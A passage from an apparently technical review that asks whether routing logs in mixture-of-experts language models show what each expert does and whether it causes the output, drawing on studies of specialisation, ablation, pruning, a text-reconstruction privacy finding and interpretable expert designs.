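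Even a clear division of work among experts need not follow human categories. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025) trained a small model to reproduce sketches of cats, faces, eyes, snowflakes and pencils. Its error was 15.7 when it learned its own way to divide the sketches among seven experts, and 16.6 when it had five experts, one for each label. The numbers of experts differ, but the learned division also did better in most other configurations. People had drawn some cats as whole bodies and others as almost human faces, so dividing the sketches by shape was more useful for reproducing them than dividing them by label.

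### Routing depends on the model's internal vectors

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that the search for experts' jobs starts in the wrong place. The router only multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, so any pattern in its choices has to come from the vectors. Their first proposition puts a limit on how differently the router can treat two tokens with vectors $x$ and $x'$:

$$\lVert Wx-Wx'\rVert\le\lVert W\Pi\rVert\,\lVert \Pi(x-x')\rVert+\lVert W(I-\Pi)(x-x')\rVert$$

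$W$ is the router's matrix, so $Wx$ lists every expert's score. $\Pi$ keeps only the directions in which the model's vectors vary most, and the last term covers everything $\Pi$ leaves out, which is usually small. Suppose $\lVert W\Pi\rVert$ is 2, the two vectors differ by 0.1 in the main directions, and the last term is negligible. The two lists of scores then differ by at most 0.2. If every expert the router selects outscores every other expert by more than 0.3, both tokens go to the same experts.

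Very different vectors can also produce similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove only that similarity between vectors is sufficient to explain similar expert use, though they call it "both necessary and sufficient". Their measurements on five models include many pairs of tokens with different vectors and similar scores. This makes a log harder to interpret, since two entries with the same expert may have little in common.

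Experts could still specialise in subjects despite this result. If a model gives medical words similar vectors, the router will tend to send them to similar experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that texts from a mathematics collection and from the general web had less similar vectors than texts within either collection. This explains why earlier studies saw different experts for different fields. Context also affects which experts a word goes to. In gpt-oss-20b, the first layer sent "apple" to much the same experts whether the text was about daily life or programming, but later layers sent it to different experts.

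### How load balancing affects specialisation

Their second proposition describes what load balancing does to the router. They assume that each vector in a batch is the sum of a part $\mu$ that all the tokens share and a part $\xi_n$ that is specific to token $n$. They use a simplified training penalty,

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{softmax}\big(W(\mu+\xi_n)\big)-\frac{1}{E}\mathbf{1}\right\rVert^2$$

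where $N$ is the number of tokens, $E$ is the number of experts and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. The penalty is zero when every expert receives the same average weight. They show that when scores are small, a router that nearly minimises the penalty must satisfy $W\mu\approx c\mathbf{1}$ for some number $c$. The shared part then adds the same amount to every expert's score and has no effect on which experts win.

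Suppose a layer has four experts and every token in a batch comes from medical text. If being medical added 2 to the first expert's score and nothing to the others, the first expert would get about 71% of the weight, and the penalty for overloading an expert would push the router to stop using this information. In a batch that mixed medicine with law and cooking, the router could use it to distinguish some tokens from others without overloading an expert.

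Whether experts can specialise by subject may therefore depend on the size and variety of the batches over which developers balance the load. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues in which models balanced over small batches used the same experts for every topic, while models balanced over large batches still used different experts for different topics. The argument about small batches applies less readily to OLMoE, whose batches contain four million tokens.

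The router suppressed the shared direction in the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing penalty, but the router in Trinity-Mini, which was balanced without one, did not. The two models also differ in their training algorithms, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalty, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick did not train any models to test it.

### The same problem, different experts

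They then tried to predict which experts a model would use. They took solutions to 30 problems from a mathematics competition, written by 60 different models, and recorded which experts three MoE models used on each text. For each text they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the work, and compared pairs of these sets by dividing the number of experts in both by the number in either.

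Different models' solutions to the same problem overlapped by about 60%. One model's solutions to different problems overlapped at least as much, and its repeated attempts at the same problem overlapped much more. Which model wrote a text therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as which problem the text addressed.

The 60% means little by itself. If a model used its experts perfectly evenly, each set would contain 80% of the experts, and two sets chosen at random would overlap by 67%. The comparisons are more informative, but they cover only competition mathematics. An expert for polynomials or LaTeX would be useful in most of these solutions, so the experiment can't show whether a model uses different experts for mathematics and law. It does show that the experts a model uses depend heavily on how a text is written.

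A model called Ling-mini used almost the same experts to read both requests in a related pair, such as requests to explain one concept in plain language and in mathematical language. When it wrote the answers, the experts stayed similar for some pairs and differed sharply for others, and the routing of the prompts did not indicate which would happen.

In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, even a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon went to nearly identical experts. The experts differed only when the model was writing its answer to the question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that these layers are already preparing the opening words of the response, which are much the same for every prompt. An overseer who wants to know how the model worked on an answer therefore needs the log of which experts it used while writing that answer.

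### Exam questions that end alike

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the most sceptical answer in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They sorted the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, into nine fields such as mathematics, law and medicine. For each field and layer, they averaged the routing weights in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B and listed the experts with the highest averages, taking as many as the model selects per token. The lists for different fields had an average overlap of about 0.87, measured the same way as above. With eight experts on each list, that means two lists share seven or eight experts. Two random lists of eight from OLMoE's 64 experts would typically share one.

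They call this recurring group a "standing committee" and conclude that specialisation is much rarer than people believe. But unless they state otherwise, they read the router only at the last token of each question. Prompts for multiple-choice tests commonly end with the same words, such as "Answer:", whatever the subject. At that point the model is about to choose a letter, which is the same task in law as in chemistry. The overlap may therefore show only that the same experts handle the end of exam questions across subjects.

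Their measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, fits this explanation. It is 0 if all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 if a few receive all of it. If a layer used the same $k$ of its $E$ experts for every question, with equal weights, the coefficient would be $1-k/E$.

| Model | $1-k/E$ | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.906 | 0.921 |
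| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.938 | 0.947 |

The measured values are slightly higher, which is what we would expect if the model chose the same experts nearly every time but gave them unequal weights. It would be strange for a model trained to spread its load evenly across experts to do this on all text. Zhuo and colleagues examined Qwen3 on 1.5 billion tokens of text and found that every expert in the three layers dominated some features, and that the ten busiest accounted for at most 30% of the links between experts and features.

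Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on web pages in ten languages, using DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They again found small groups of experts, or committees, with much of the routing weight, and concluded that the exam format was not responsible. Their lists of committee members suggest otherwise. In the 14 layers for which they print both results, the web pages produced 28 committee members, and only 8 of these were also on the committee for exam questions in the same layer. About one would be expected by chance. So a few experts seem to be active on very different kinds of text, but most of the committee changes with the material.

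The format of a task also affects which neurons inside the experts matter most. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that, when the content was similar, a model's most important neurons for multiple-choice questions and for ordinary text generation overlapped by only 35%. Within one format, the overlap between different samples was 61% to 67%. Reading the router at every token, on questions in several formats, would show how much of the 0.87 is due to the prompts.

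### Text recovered from expert choices

A routing log can contain a lot of information even if nobody can name what the experts do. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a network to reconstruct a text from the list of experts that gpt-oss-20b used on it, without the routing weights or the model's internal vectors. A simple version identified a token 63.1% of the time from the experts used on it in all 24 layers. A version given the experts for 32 tokens in a row recovered 91.2% of the tokens.

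The router selects 4 of 32 experts in each layer, which allows 35,960 combinations per layer. Over 24 layers, that gives at most

$$24\,\log_2\binom{32}{4}\approx 363\ \text{bits per token}$$

Some combinations are much more common than others, which lowers this limit to 206 bits. The layers' choices are also related, so the true figure is lower still. But identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits. The attack needs many texts paired with their routing logs from the same or a closely related model. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test it on long passages, on other models or with layers missing.

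This is strong evidence that expert choices depend on the input, but not that they make sense to a person. If a router assigned every word to experts by an arbitrary code, the words would be even easier to recover, yet the experts would have no recognisable subjects. The reconstruction also uses the combination of experts across all layers, whereas a label describes one expert at a time. And it recovers the input words, which an overseer usually has already. The result does raise a privacy concern for companies that keep routing logs for auditing, and Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting the logs as carefully as the text itself.

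### Where the studies agree

Zhou and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the earlier findings. They scored each neuron in six models by the size of its contribution to the layer's output on a given kind of text:

$$I=\sqrt{\sum_{t}\big(g(t)\,a(t)\big)^2}\;\lVert w\rVert$$

Here $g(t)$ is the expert's routing weight for token $t$, $a(t)$ is the neuron's activity, and $w$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the output. The top 6.25% of neurons were selected for samples of several kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples of different kinds and about 6% expected for random sets.

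The neurons that only one field used were spread unevenly over many experts. For each field, 13% to 23% of the experts held an unusually large share of these neurons, and together those experts held 66% to 83% of them. The router also sent those experts a larger share of that field's tokens than of other fields' tokens. The difference ranged from 4 percentage points in an older Qwen model to 26 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. An expert can therefore be used more for medicine than for other fields and still process a good deal of code.

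The other studies, including those with sceptical titles, are compatible with this picture. Experts are not interchangeable, and the text that reaches them is not a random sample. But few experts correspond to a whole subject such as law or biology. Their recognisable jobs are mostly narrower and often concern the form of a text, and one expert may have two unrelated jobs. The studies disagree on how often one short phrase covers most of what an expert does. The answer seems to vary with the model and with how strictly the researchers score the phrase.

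How useful an expert's number is to someone reading a log therefore depends on the expert. In Qwen3, "Expert 50, layer 30" is a reasonable hint that the text involves Java. "Expert 72" in the same layer could mean that the text involves a search algorithm or a sore shoulder, or that the model had just reached the word "the".

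## Does the expert that the router chose determine the output?

A reader who sees the log entry "expert 50, layer 30" can guess that the text involves Java, but can't tell whether expert 50 affected what the model wrote next. Four facts about an expert are easy to confuse: that the router chose it, its routing weight, its contribution, and what would change without it. A log usually shows only the first two.

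Suppose a model writes "1995" if a score is above 1, and another word otherwise. The rest of the model contributes 0.5 to the score. The router has chosen two experts, and both raise the score.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Size of output | 0.1 | 2 |
| Contribution | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| Score without this expert | 1.10 | 0.57 |
| Word without this expert | "1995" | another word |

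With both experts, the score is 1.17. Expert B contributes more despite its smaller weight, as in the earlier example with four experts, and only removing expert B changes the word. If the rest of the model had supplied 2 instead of 0.5, removing expert B would not have changed the word either, although its contribution would have been the same.

Herbst and colleagues measured only contributions in their attribution test. Switching off single experts can have large effects, at least in a model designed to make its experts easy to interpret. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports one case, from a 2026 experiment, in which this cut a word's probability from 15.6% to 3.9%.

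### When either expert would have been enough

Now suppose two experts each supply 1.2 and the rest of the model supplies nothing. Removing either one leaves 1.2, which is still above 1, so the word stays the same. Removing both leaves 0 and changes the word. A researcher who ablates one expert at a time would conclude that neither matters.

The same problem arises in law, where the "but-for" test counts something as a cause only if the result would not have happened without it. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl give the example of two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, when either match is enough to burn down the whole forest. Neither match passes the but-for test. Under their definition, an event can still be an actual cause if the result would depend on it with some other factors changed, as long as those changes do not disturb the process that led to the result.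 Without the second match, whether the forest burned would depend on the first, so the first match is a cause. The same reasoning makes the second match a cause, and it applies to each of the two experts as well.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows other factors to be held fixed only at their actual values. The two matches are then parts of one joint cause. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that a definition of causation is the right one. The choice of definition makes little difference to someone studying experts, because both definitions give each expert a role that removing experts one at a time misses.

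Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* makes this a matter of degree. An event's degree of responsibility for a result is $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the smallest number of other things that must change before the result depends on the event. A voter on the winning side of a 6–5 election has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 election, five others must change sides before one vote is decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. Each of the two experts above has a responsibility of 1/2, and if eight experts could each have produced the word alone, each would have 1/8.

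A cause can also be hard to detect when a substitute would have had the same effect. In a standard example that Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Similarly, when a router is barred from choosing an expert, the substitute it chooses may supply much the same thing. Halpern's solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, then ask whether the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw. The equivalent test for an expert is to set its output to zero and allow no substitute. This measures what the expert did on this token, whereas barring the expert measures whether the model could have managed without it.

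Researchers have found such backups in language models. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), ablating one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, can make another compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to produce backups. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes one way to find backups by removing the main components, then looking for others whose removal now does more damage than before.

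Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that tests by intervention systematically miss redundant causes. Also, even when each event in a chain depends on the one before it, the last may not depend on the first. A hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him and survives because he ducked, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. An early expert could likewise change what a later expert does without changing the answer. That expert matters to an engineer who wants to know how the model reached the answer, though an overseer who only wants to know whether the answer would have been different can ignore it.

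### An audit of usage statistics

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether an expert's usage predicts the effect of removing it. They used three fairly small models, OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and calculated four statistics for each expert on Wikipedia text: how often the router chose it, the size of its output, its average routing weight when chosen, and how much its activity varied.

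They then took 200 token positions in each of five layers per model. At each position, they found the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic, set its output to zero, and recorded the rise in loss. The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. They did the same for the lowest-ranked active expert and summarised the differences as

$$d=\frac{\text{mean of }(\Delta L_{\text{high}}-\Delta L_{\text{low}})}{\text{standard deviation of }(\Delta L_{\text{high}}-\Delta L_{\text{low}})}$$

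If a statistic identifies the experts that matter, $d$ should be clearly positive. If the differences are normally distributed, a $d$ of 0.23 would mean that removing the higher-ranked expert did more damage at about 59% of positions, compared with 50% for a useless statistic.

None of the 60 combinations of statistic, model and layer passed their significance tests. As a control, they ranked the experts by routing weight on the token itself, the number a detailed log would show. By their count, this ranking predicted the damage in only one of 15 cases, OLMoE's last layer, with a $d$ of 0.231. The averages below come from their full results.

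| Ranking | Average $d$ | Range of $d$ | Positive values (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often chosen | 0.03 | −0.13 to 0.16 | 10 |
| Size of output | 0.06 | −0.10 to 0.16 | 14 |
| Average routing weight | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.13 | 8 |
| Variation in activity | 0.06 | −0.10 to 0.22 | 12 |
| Routing weight on this token | 0.08 | −0.11 to 0.23 | 13 |

Engmann and colleagues argue that the signs vary as they would if there were no effect. That is doubtful for output size, where 14 of 15 values are positive. Fifteen coin tosses would give at least 14 heads about once in 2,000 tries, although the 15 values may not be fully independent. But if the effect is real, it is tiny, since an average $d$ of 0.06 would mean picking the more important expert at about 52% of positions.

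The contrast with the token's own routing weight is also weaker than they suggest. They discarded a value of 0.222 for variation in activity because it failed a second test that doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution. The value of 0.231 for routing weight had a lower $p$-value on that test (0.019 against 0.036), but it also missed the corrected threshold of 0.01 for the control. By the same rule, none of the five rankings passed anywhere.

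In a separate analysis of the Qwen model, an expert's routing weight was a reasonable guide to how much it changed the layer's output, but the size of that change was a poor guide to its effect on the model's final scores. The rank correlation between routing weight and change in the layer's output was between 0.56 and 0.74, though some correlation is to be expected because the weight is one factor in an expert's contribution. The correlation between the size of the change and its effect on the final scores was 0.08 in the first layer and between 0.28 and 0.39 in the other four.

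Engmann and colleagues also removed several experts at once from a single OLMoE layer, starting with those that had the largest routing weights. In the early and middle layers they tested, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats, equivalent to about an 8% drop in the probability of the actual next token. In the last layer, removing one expert raised the average loss by 0.082 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431. Removing seven from that layer made almost no difference at a typical position, but at one position in twenty it raised the loss by at least 2.6 nats, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to less than 4%.

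The researchers attribute the small effects in earlier layers to redundancy, but those layers may have little influence on the next token whatever their experts do. Removing one expert shifted the layer's output by 0.004 on average in the first layer and by 0.170 in the last. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would need to remove the eighth expert too. If the experts are redundant, the loss should then jump, as it does in the earlier example when both sufficient experts are removed.

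The audit has other limits. Each value of $d$ has a margin of error of about 0.14, which could hide a modest effect. All the text came from one collection of Wikipedia articles. In the main test, the researchers removed one expert at one position and measured only the prediction at that position, so they would have missed any damage to later words.

### Deleting experts for good

Developers delete experts to save memory, which provides a second source of evidence. Here the expert is gone for every token, and the router picks a substitute each time. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score each expert by its average contribution over the tokens it receives:

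$$S_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j} g_j(x)\,\lVert E_j(x)\rVert$$

One paper reports a loss of at most 2% on code generation after deleting the lowest-scoring half of the experts from two very large models. So half the experts in a model can be dispensable for a task, even though many of them would have appeared in the routing logs.

Usage statistics predict the effect of deleting experts better than they predicted the effect at single tokens, but some are much better than others. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of choosing experts to delete, each under 54 conditions, in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*. Deleting the least-used experts gave the worst result in 43 conditions, while choosing experts by a score based on their contributions gave the worst result in five. This difference counts against Engmann and colleagues' suggestion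 that deletion works because almost any choice of experts is harmless.

Other researchers have had more success with frequency. In *UMoE* (2026), frequency performed about as well as average contribution, though the developers then rebuilt and retrained the model, which may have repaired some of the damage. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) also reports that frequency is an effective guide, but as part of a method that accounts for similarities between experts.

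Scoring experts one at a time also misses their joint effects. If two experts with contributions of size $a$ and $b$ disappear together, Tseng and colleagues' bound on the squared error grows with

$$(a+b)^2=a^2+b^2+2ab$$

With $a=b=0.6$, the separate terms add up to 0.72, but the total is 1.44. In one model, the terms for pairs of experts averaged 33% of the terms for single experts. Including the pair terms improved results on difficult programming tasks by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the researchers deleted 40% to 50% of the experts. But the formula uses only the sizes of contributions, so it doesn't distinguish two experts that cancel each other out from two that reinforce each other. *RAZOR* (2026) raises a related problem, that common scores don't account for what the layer computes once a substitute has taken over.

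Some models depend heavily on a few experts. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model's average score on nine tests fell from 70.2 to 55.0, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 89.6 to 42.4. Removing randomly chosen experts made no difference. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten experts lowered the average score on five harder tests from 75.6 to 1.8.

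Su and colleagues identified the same experts whether they used web text, Chinese exam questions or computer code, so these experts are not specialists in mathematics. They produce extremely large values in the early layers, which the model depends on to form "attention sinks", tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever they mean. Like the transistors that all three video games needed, such an expert is necessary for almost any answer, so naming it does little to explain why the model gave one answer rather than another.

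DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two experts of this kind, which Su and colleagues located in layers 3 and 4. Engmann and colleagues' audit could not have found them because it covered only layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, found both extremes in Mixtral by removing experts in many combinations. They used Shapley values, which average an expert's effect over the possible orders of adding experts. In the example with two sufficient experts, whichever is added first changes the word and the other adds nothing, so each scores 1/2. One expert in an early layer, apparently the one that Su and colleagues identified, was important for arithmetic, languages and capital cities. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer had little effect. On a separate set of mathematics problems,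 removing the 70 experts that had contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by only 14%, from about 65%, but removing the 40 that had contributed most reduced it to zero.

### Earlier disputes about attention, saliency and stored facts

Researchers have mistaken other visible quantities for causes. Attention weights control how much a model draws on each word when it processes another. Jain and Wallace (*Attention is not Explanation*, 2019) found that these weights often didn't correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), a reply titled "Attention is not not Explanation" questioned the test because the substitute weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) reports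 a mixed result like the one for routing weights. The word with the highest weight often had more effect than others, but in many cases it had little.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that some methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor its training data, like a program that traces outlines. Newer methods can pass this check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a model whose maps change greatly when researchers randomise its parameters. This shows that the maps depend on the model, but it doesn't establish that the highlighted parts caused the decision.

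The third case concerns facts stored in language models. Researchers had located these facts by intervening, disrupting a model's internal state and seeing which layers could restore the right answer. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) found that a fact's location gave almost no indication of which layer to edit to change it. An overseer could face the same problem with experts, since the expert whose removal breaks an answer may not be the best one to retrain.

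### Routes that the router did not take

An expert's effect also depends on what the router would otherwise have chosen. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the router's choice with 32 alternatives for the same token. To create each alternative, they added random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-ranked experts and took the new top eight. They then ran the rest of the model unchanged and recorded the probability of the actual next token. The table gives results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B on correct solutions to hard mathematics problems, with tokens grouped by the average probability the alternatives gave them.

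| | Above 90% | 50% to 90% | 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability with the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best of the 33 routes | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Router's choice was the best | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

For nearly four-fifths of the tokens, the model would almost certainly have written the same thing with a different set of experts in that layer. The choice mattered much more for the hardest 7%, where the best route raised the token's probability by 20.4 percentage points. On those tokens, the router's choice was best only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% for a random pick from the 33 routes. In three other models, the best route raised the probability of hard tokens by between 11.8 and 24.9 points.

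These figures make the router look worse than it probably is. Yoon and colleagues picked the best route after seeing which token was correct, and the best of 33 attempts will beat a typical attempt even if the differences are random. The way they created the alternatives may also explain why the router could do worse than chance. Noise spreads the alternatives in many directions around the router's choice, so the best and worst routes will mostly be alternatives. But the router's choice was among the ten best for 36.7% of the hard tokens, slightly more than the 30.3% expected by chance. A token's low probability also doesn't always mean a difficult step in the reasoning. If "so" and "therefore" would both have been fine, a route that favours the one in the recorded solution isn't better.

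Yoon and colleagues' explanation of how poor choices could survive training is more convincing. Training adjusts the router's score $s_j$ for expert $j$ according to

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j}=\mathbf{1}\{j\in S\}\;g_j\;\big(\nabla_h C\cdot(E_j(x)-h)\big)$$

where $C$ is the loss, $S$ is the set of chosen experts and $h$ is the layer's output. The first factor is 1 for a chosen expert and 0 for every other. If experts 2 and 4 process a token, training can find that expert 4 deserved more weight than expert 2. It can't find that expert 1 would have been better than both, because expert 1 never ran on that token. Load balancing may lead the router to try other experts more often, but the balancing signal depends on how evenly the router spreads its choices, not on which expert would have predicted the token best.

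Yoon and colleagues tested whether the router could do better by retraining only the last layer's router on comparisons between its choices and better alternatives. The model then solved slightly more competition problems within a given number of attempts. On the original model's solutions, the new router picked the best route for 1.9% of the hard tokens, up from 0.6%. But the probability of the actual next token under the router's choices fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, and the gap between that probability and the best route's grew from 19.2 to 21.9 percentage points. Better combinations of experts may exist for many hard tokens, but this router did not learn to pick most of them without access to the next token.

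## Can a model be built so that its active component is informative?

With an ordinary MoE model, researchers can only work out what each expert does after training. Some try to avoid this guesswork by looking for a better record than the routing weight, making each expert simple enough to understand, or controlling which part of the model learns from which data.

### Describing experts by what they contribute

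A reward model scores answers to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train chatbots towards answers that people prefer. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, studied reward models in which the score is a weighted average from 20 experts:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{20}\pi_k(x)\,r_k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi_k(x)$ is the routing weight and $r_k$ is the expert's own score. The router's only input is the prompt, so an expert has the same weight whether the answer is good or bad. The weight shows which prompts an expert receives, but not which answers it scores highly.

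Their method, CoCo (short for "contribution contrast"), multiplies the weight by how differently the expert scores two answers, $y$ and $y'$:

$$c_k=\pi_k(x)\,\big|r_k(x,y)-r_k(x,y')\big|$$

Suppose expert A has a weight of 0.7 and scores the two answers 1.5 and 1.4, while expert B has a weight of 0.3 and scores them 2.0 and 0.5. Expert A's value is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and expert B's is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, so B accounts for most of the difference between the answers' weighted scores.

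To describe an expert, the researchers had a language model summarise what the ten pairs of answers with the highest $c_k$ had in common. In a model trained on Reddit replies, one expert favoured statute citations and practical steps in answers to legal questions, and another favoured blunt, sardonic humour. But on a broader dataset, three of the 20 experts received the same description, "Exact adherence to output-format constraints".

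On the Reddit data, an expert preferred the same answer as the whole model in 93% of the pairs that CoCo picked for it, compared with 78% of the pairs picked by routing weight in the same model. Part of this gain comes from how CoCo picks pairs. The model's preference is the sum of the experts' contributions, so a large contribution from one expert makes the model more likely to prefer the same answer as that expert.

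Removing the expert changed the model's decision in only 7.9% of CoCo's pairs, slightly less than the 8.3% for pairs picked by routing weight. Removing an expert changes the decision only if the remaining experts together prefer the other answer, and $c_k$ doesn't measure that. In the example above, both experts prefer the first answer, so it still wins by 0.07 without expert B.

High agreement can also mean that the experts have not specialized. When Wang, Mu and colleagues left out the training penalties that keep experts different, all the experts learned nearly the same preferences. Agreement rose to 99.8%, and removing an expert almost never changed a decision.

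On the broader dataset, an older method that uses routing weights for both training and description did better than CoCo on one measure of specialisation. Its experts were right about their selected pairs 17.8 percentage points more often than the other experts were, compared with 1.7 points for CoCo. CoCo's experts were right 94% of the time on their pairs, so the other experts must have been right about 93% of the time. Many of these pairs were apparently easy enough for almost any expert to judge. On Reddit, CoCo had the larger advantage, 3.2 points compared with 0.1.

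A measure based on contributions can also produce the same log entry for every input. In *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition*, Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar (2026) combined seven experts that used text, voice, face or a combination of these to recognise emotions. They weighted each expert by its features' SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Averaging these values over each expert's features gave nearly equal weights. When they summed the values instead, one expert dominated in every test case, mainly the one that used all three sources and so had the most features. Accuracy improved, but a log of the dominant expert would have provided little information about any particular case.

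### Very small experts

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* describes a language model with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers, where an expert consists of only two vectors:

$$E_i(x)=\mathrm{SiLU}(d_i\cdot x)\,u_i$$

The expert compares the token's vector $x$ with its reading vector $d_i$ and gets a single number. It passes that number through SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. It then multiplies its writing vector $u_i$ by the result, so it can only add a multiple of $u_i$, whatever the input.

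The researchers interpreted an expert by listing the ten words whose scores its writing vector raises most. One expert's list includes "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome", and another's includes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". The paper calls such experts "monosemantic by construction", that is, given a single meaning by their design.

The researchers' own count contradicts this. About 15% of the 8,192 experts had a list from one clear category. Another 8% turned one kind of word into another, such as verb stems into endings, and 12% handled very common tokens and formatting marks. The other 65% had several meanings to a moderate degree.

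The design guarantees one direction per expert, but one direction can have several meanings. If a writing vector raises the scores of "Rome" and "basil" equally, the expert promotes both whenever it is active. On the input side, a month and an opening bracket may give the same number when the expert compares them with $d_i$, and the expert then responds to both in the same way. Monet, an earlier model with about 262,000 experts, was also designed to have one meaning per expert, at a larger scale.

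The small size does make experiments easy. The researchers gave the model the words "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" and, one layer at a time, switched off the expert with the largest routing weight. Switching off expert 420 in layer 6 lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%, the drop mentioned earlier. This was the largest disturbance in the experiment, so it doesn't show what a typical expert does. The researchers also chose the expert by its weight, not its word list, so the result doesn't test whether the list was right.

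A second experiment did test the lists, by barring the router from choosing one labelled expert on prompts that suited its label. The probability of time words fell by 34% without the time expert, and the probability of place words fell by 23% without the place expert. Barring the expert for number words or the one for connecting words such as "Moreover" changed almost nothing, because the router rarely chose either on these prompts. A word list shows which words an expert would promote if it ran, but it is little help in predicting when the router will choose that expert.

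As a control, the researchers barred a random expert, which had no effect. But only about 1% of a layer's experts run on any token, so a random expert would usually have been idle anyway. Barring another active expert would have been a fairer comparison.

The router in this model chooses the experts whose stored vectors point in the direction closest to that of the token's vector, much like the router that sent "December" to expert 240. The researchers could steer the model by moving a token's vector towards an expert's stored vector. In one comparison, this raised the probability of time words by 107%, while a similar intervention on an ordinary router raised the probability of place words by 293%. Steering therefore doesn't need a similarity-based router, though the figures don't show which router is easier to steer because the word categories differ.

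The researchers argue that similarity-based routing still has an advantage, because people can read an expert's function from its stored vector without running any prompts. This advantage seems smaller than they suggest, since the word lists come from the writing vectors, which don't depend on the type of router.

### Experts that people can read

An expert can also be a formula or a small decision tree. In *Interpretable Mixture of Experts*, Ismail, Arik and colleagues (2022) built systems for tabular and time-series data in which an assigner sends each case to exactly one such expert. If the assigner is readable too, the log entry works like "rule 1" in the loan list, because anyone can look up both why the expert was chosen and how it calculated the result.

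They print a complete example with two experts that forecast electricity use from three recent readings. The assigner calculates a score for each expert from the readings and the experts' recent errors. If expert 1 has the higher score, the forecast is

$$-0.049\,x_{t-1}-0.29\,x_{t-2}+1.17\,x_{t-3}$$

and otherwise it is

$$-0.081\,x_{t-1}-0.23\,x_{t-2}+1.13\,x_{t-3}$$

The whole system is visible, but the two formulas are so similar that the choice between them often makes little difference. If all three readings are 1, expert 1 forecasts 0.831 and expert 2 forecasts 0.819. A reader of the log would know which expert acted and why, but could still learn almost nothing from it about why the forecast was high or low.

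Ismail and colleagues also asked 15 people to predict whether a change in the input would raise, lower or not affect a sales forecast. Participants were right 69% of the time when shown the readable expert's weights and 42% when shown SHAP values for a neural network. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The two explanations described different models, so the gap may be partly because linear formulas are easier to predict. Even an exact formula can mislead people in this task, because changing the input may cause the assigner to pick a different expert.

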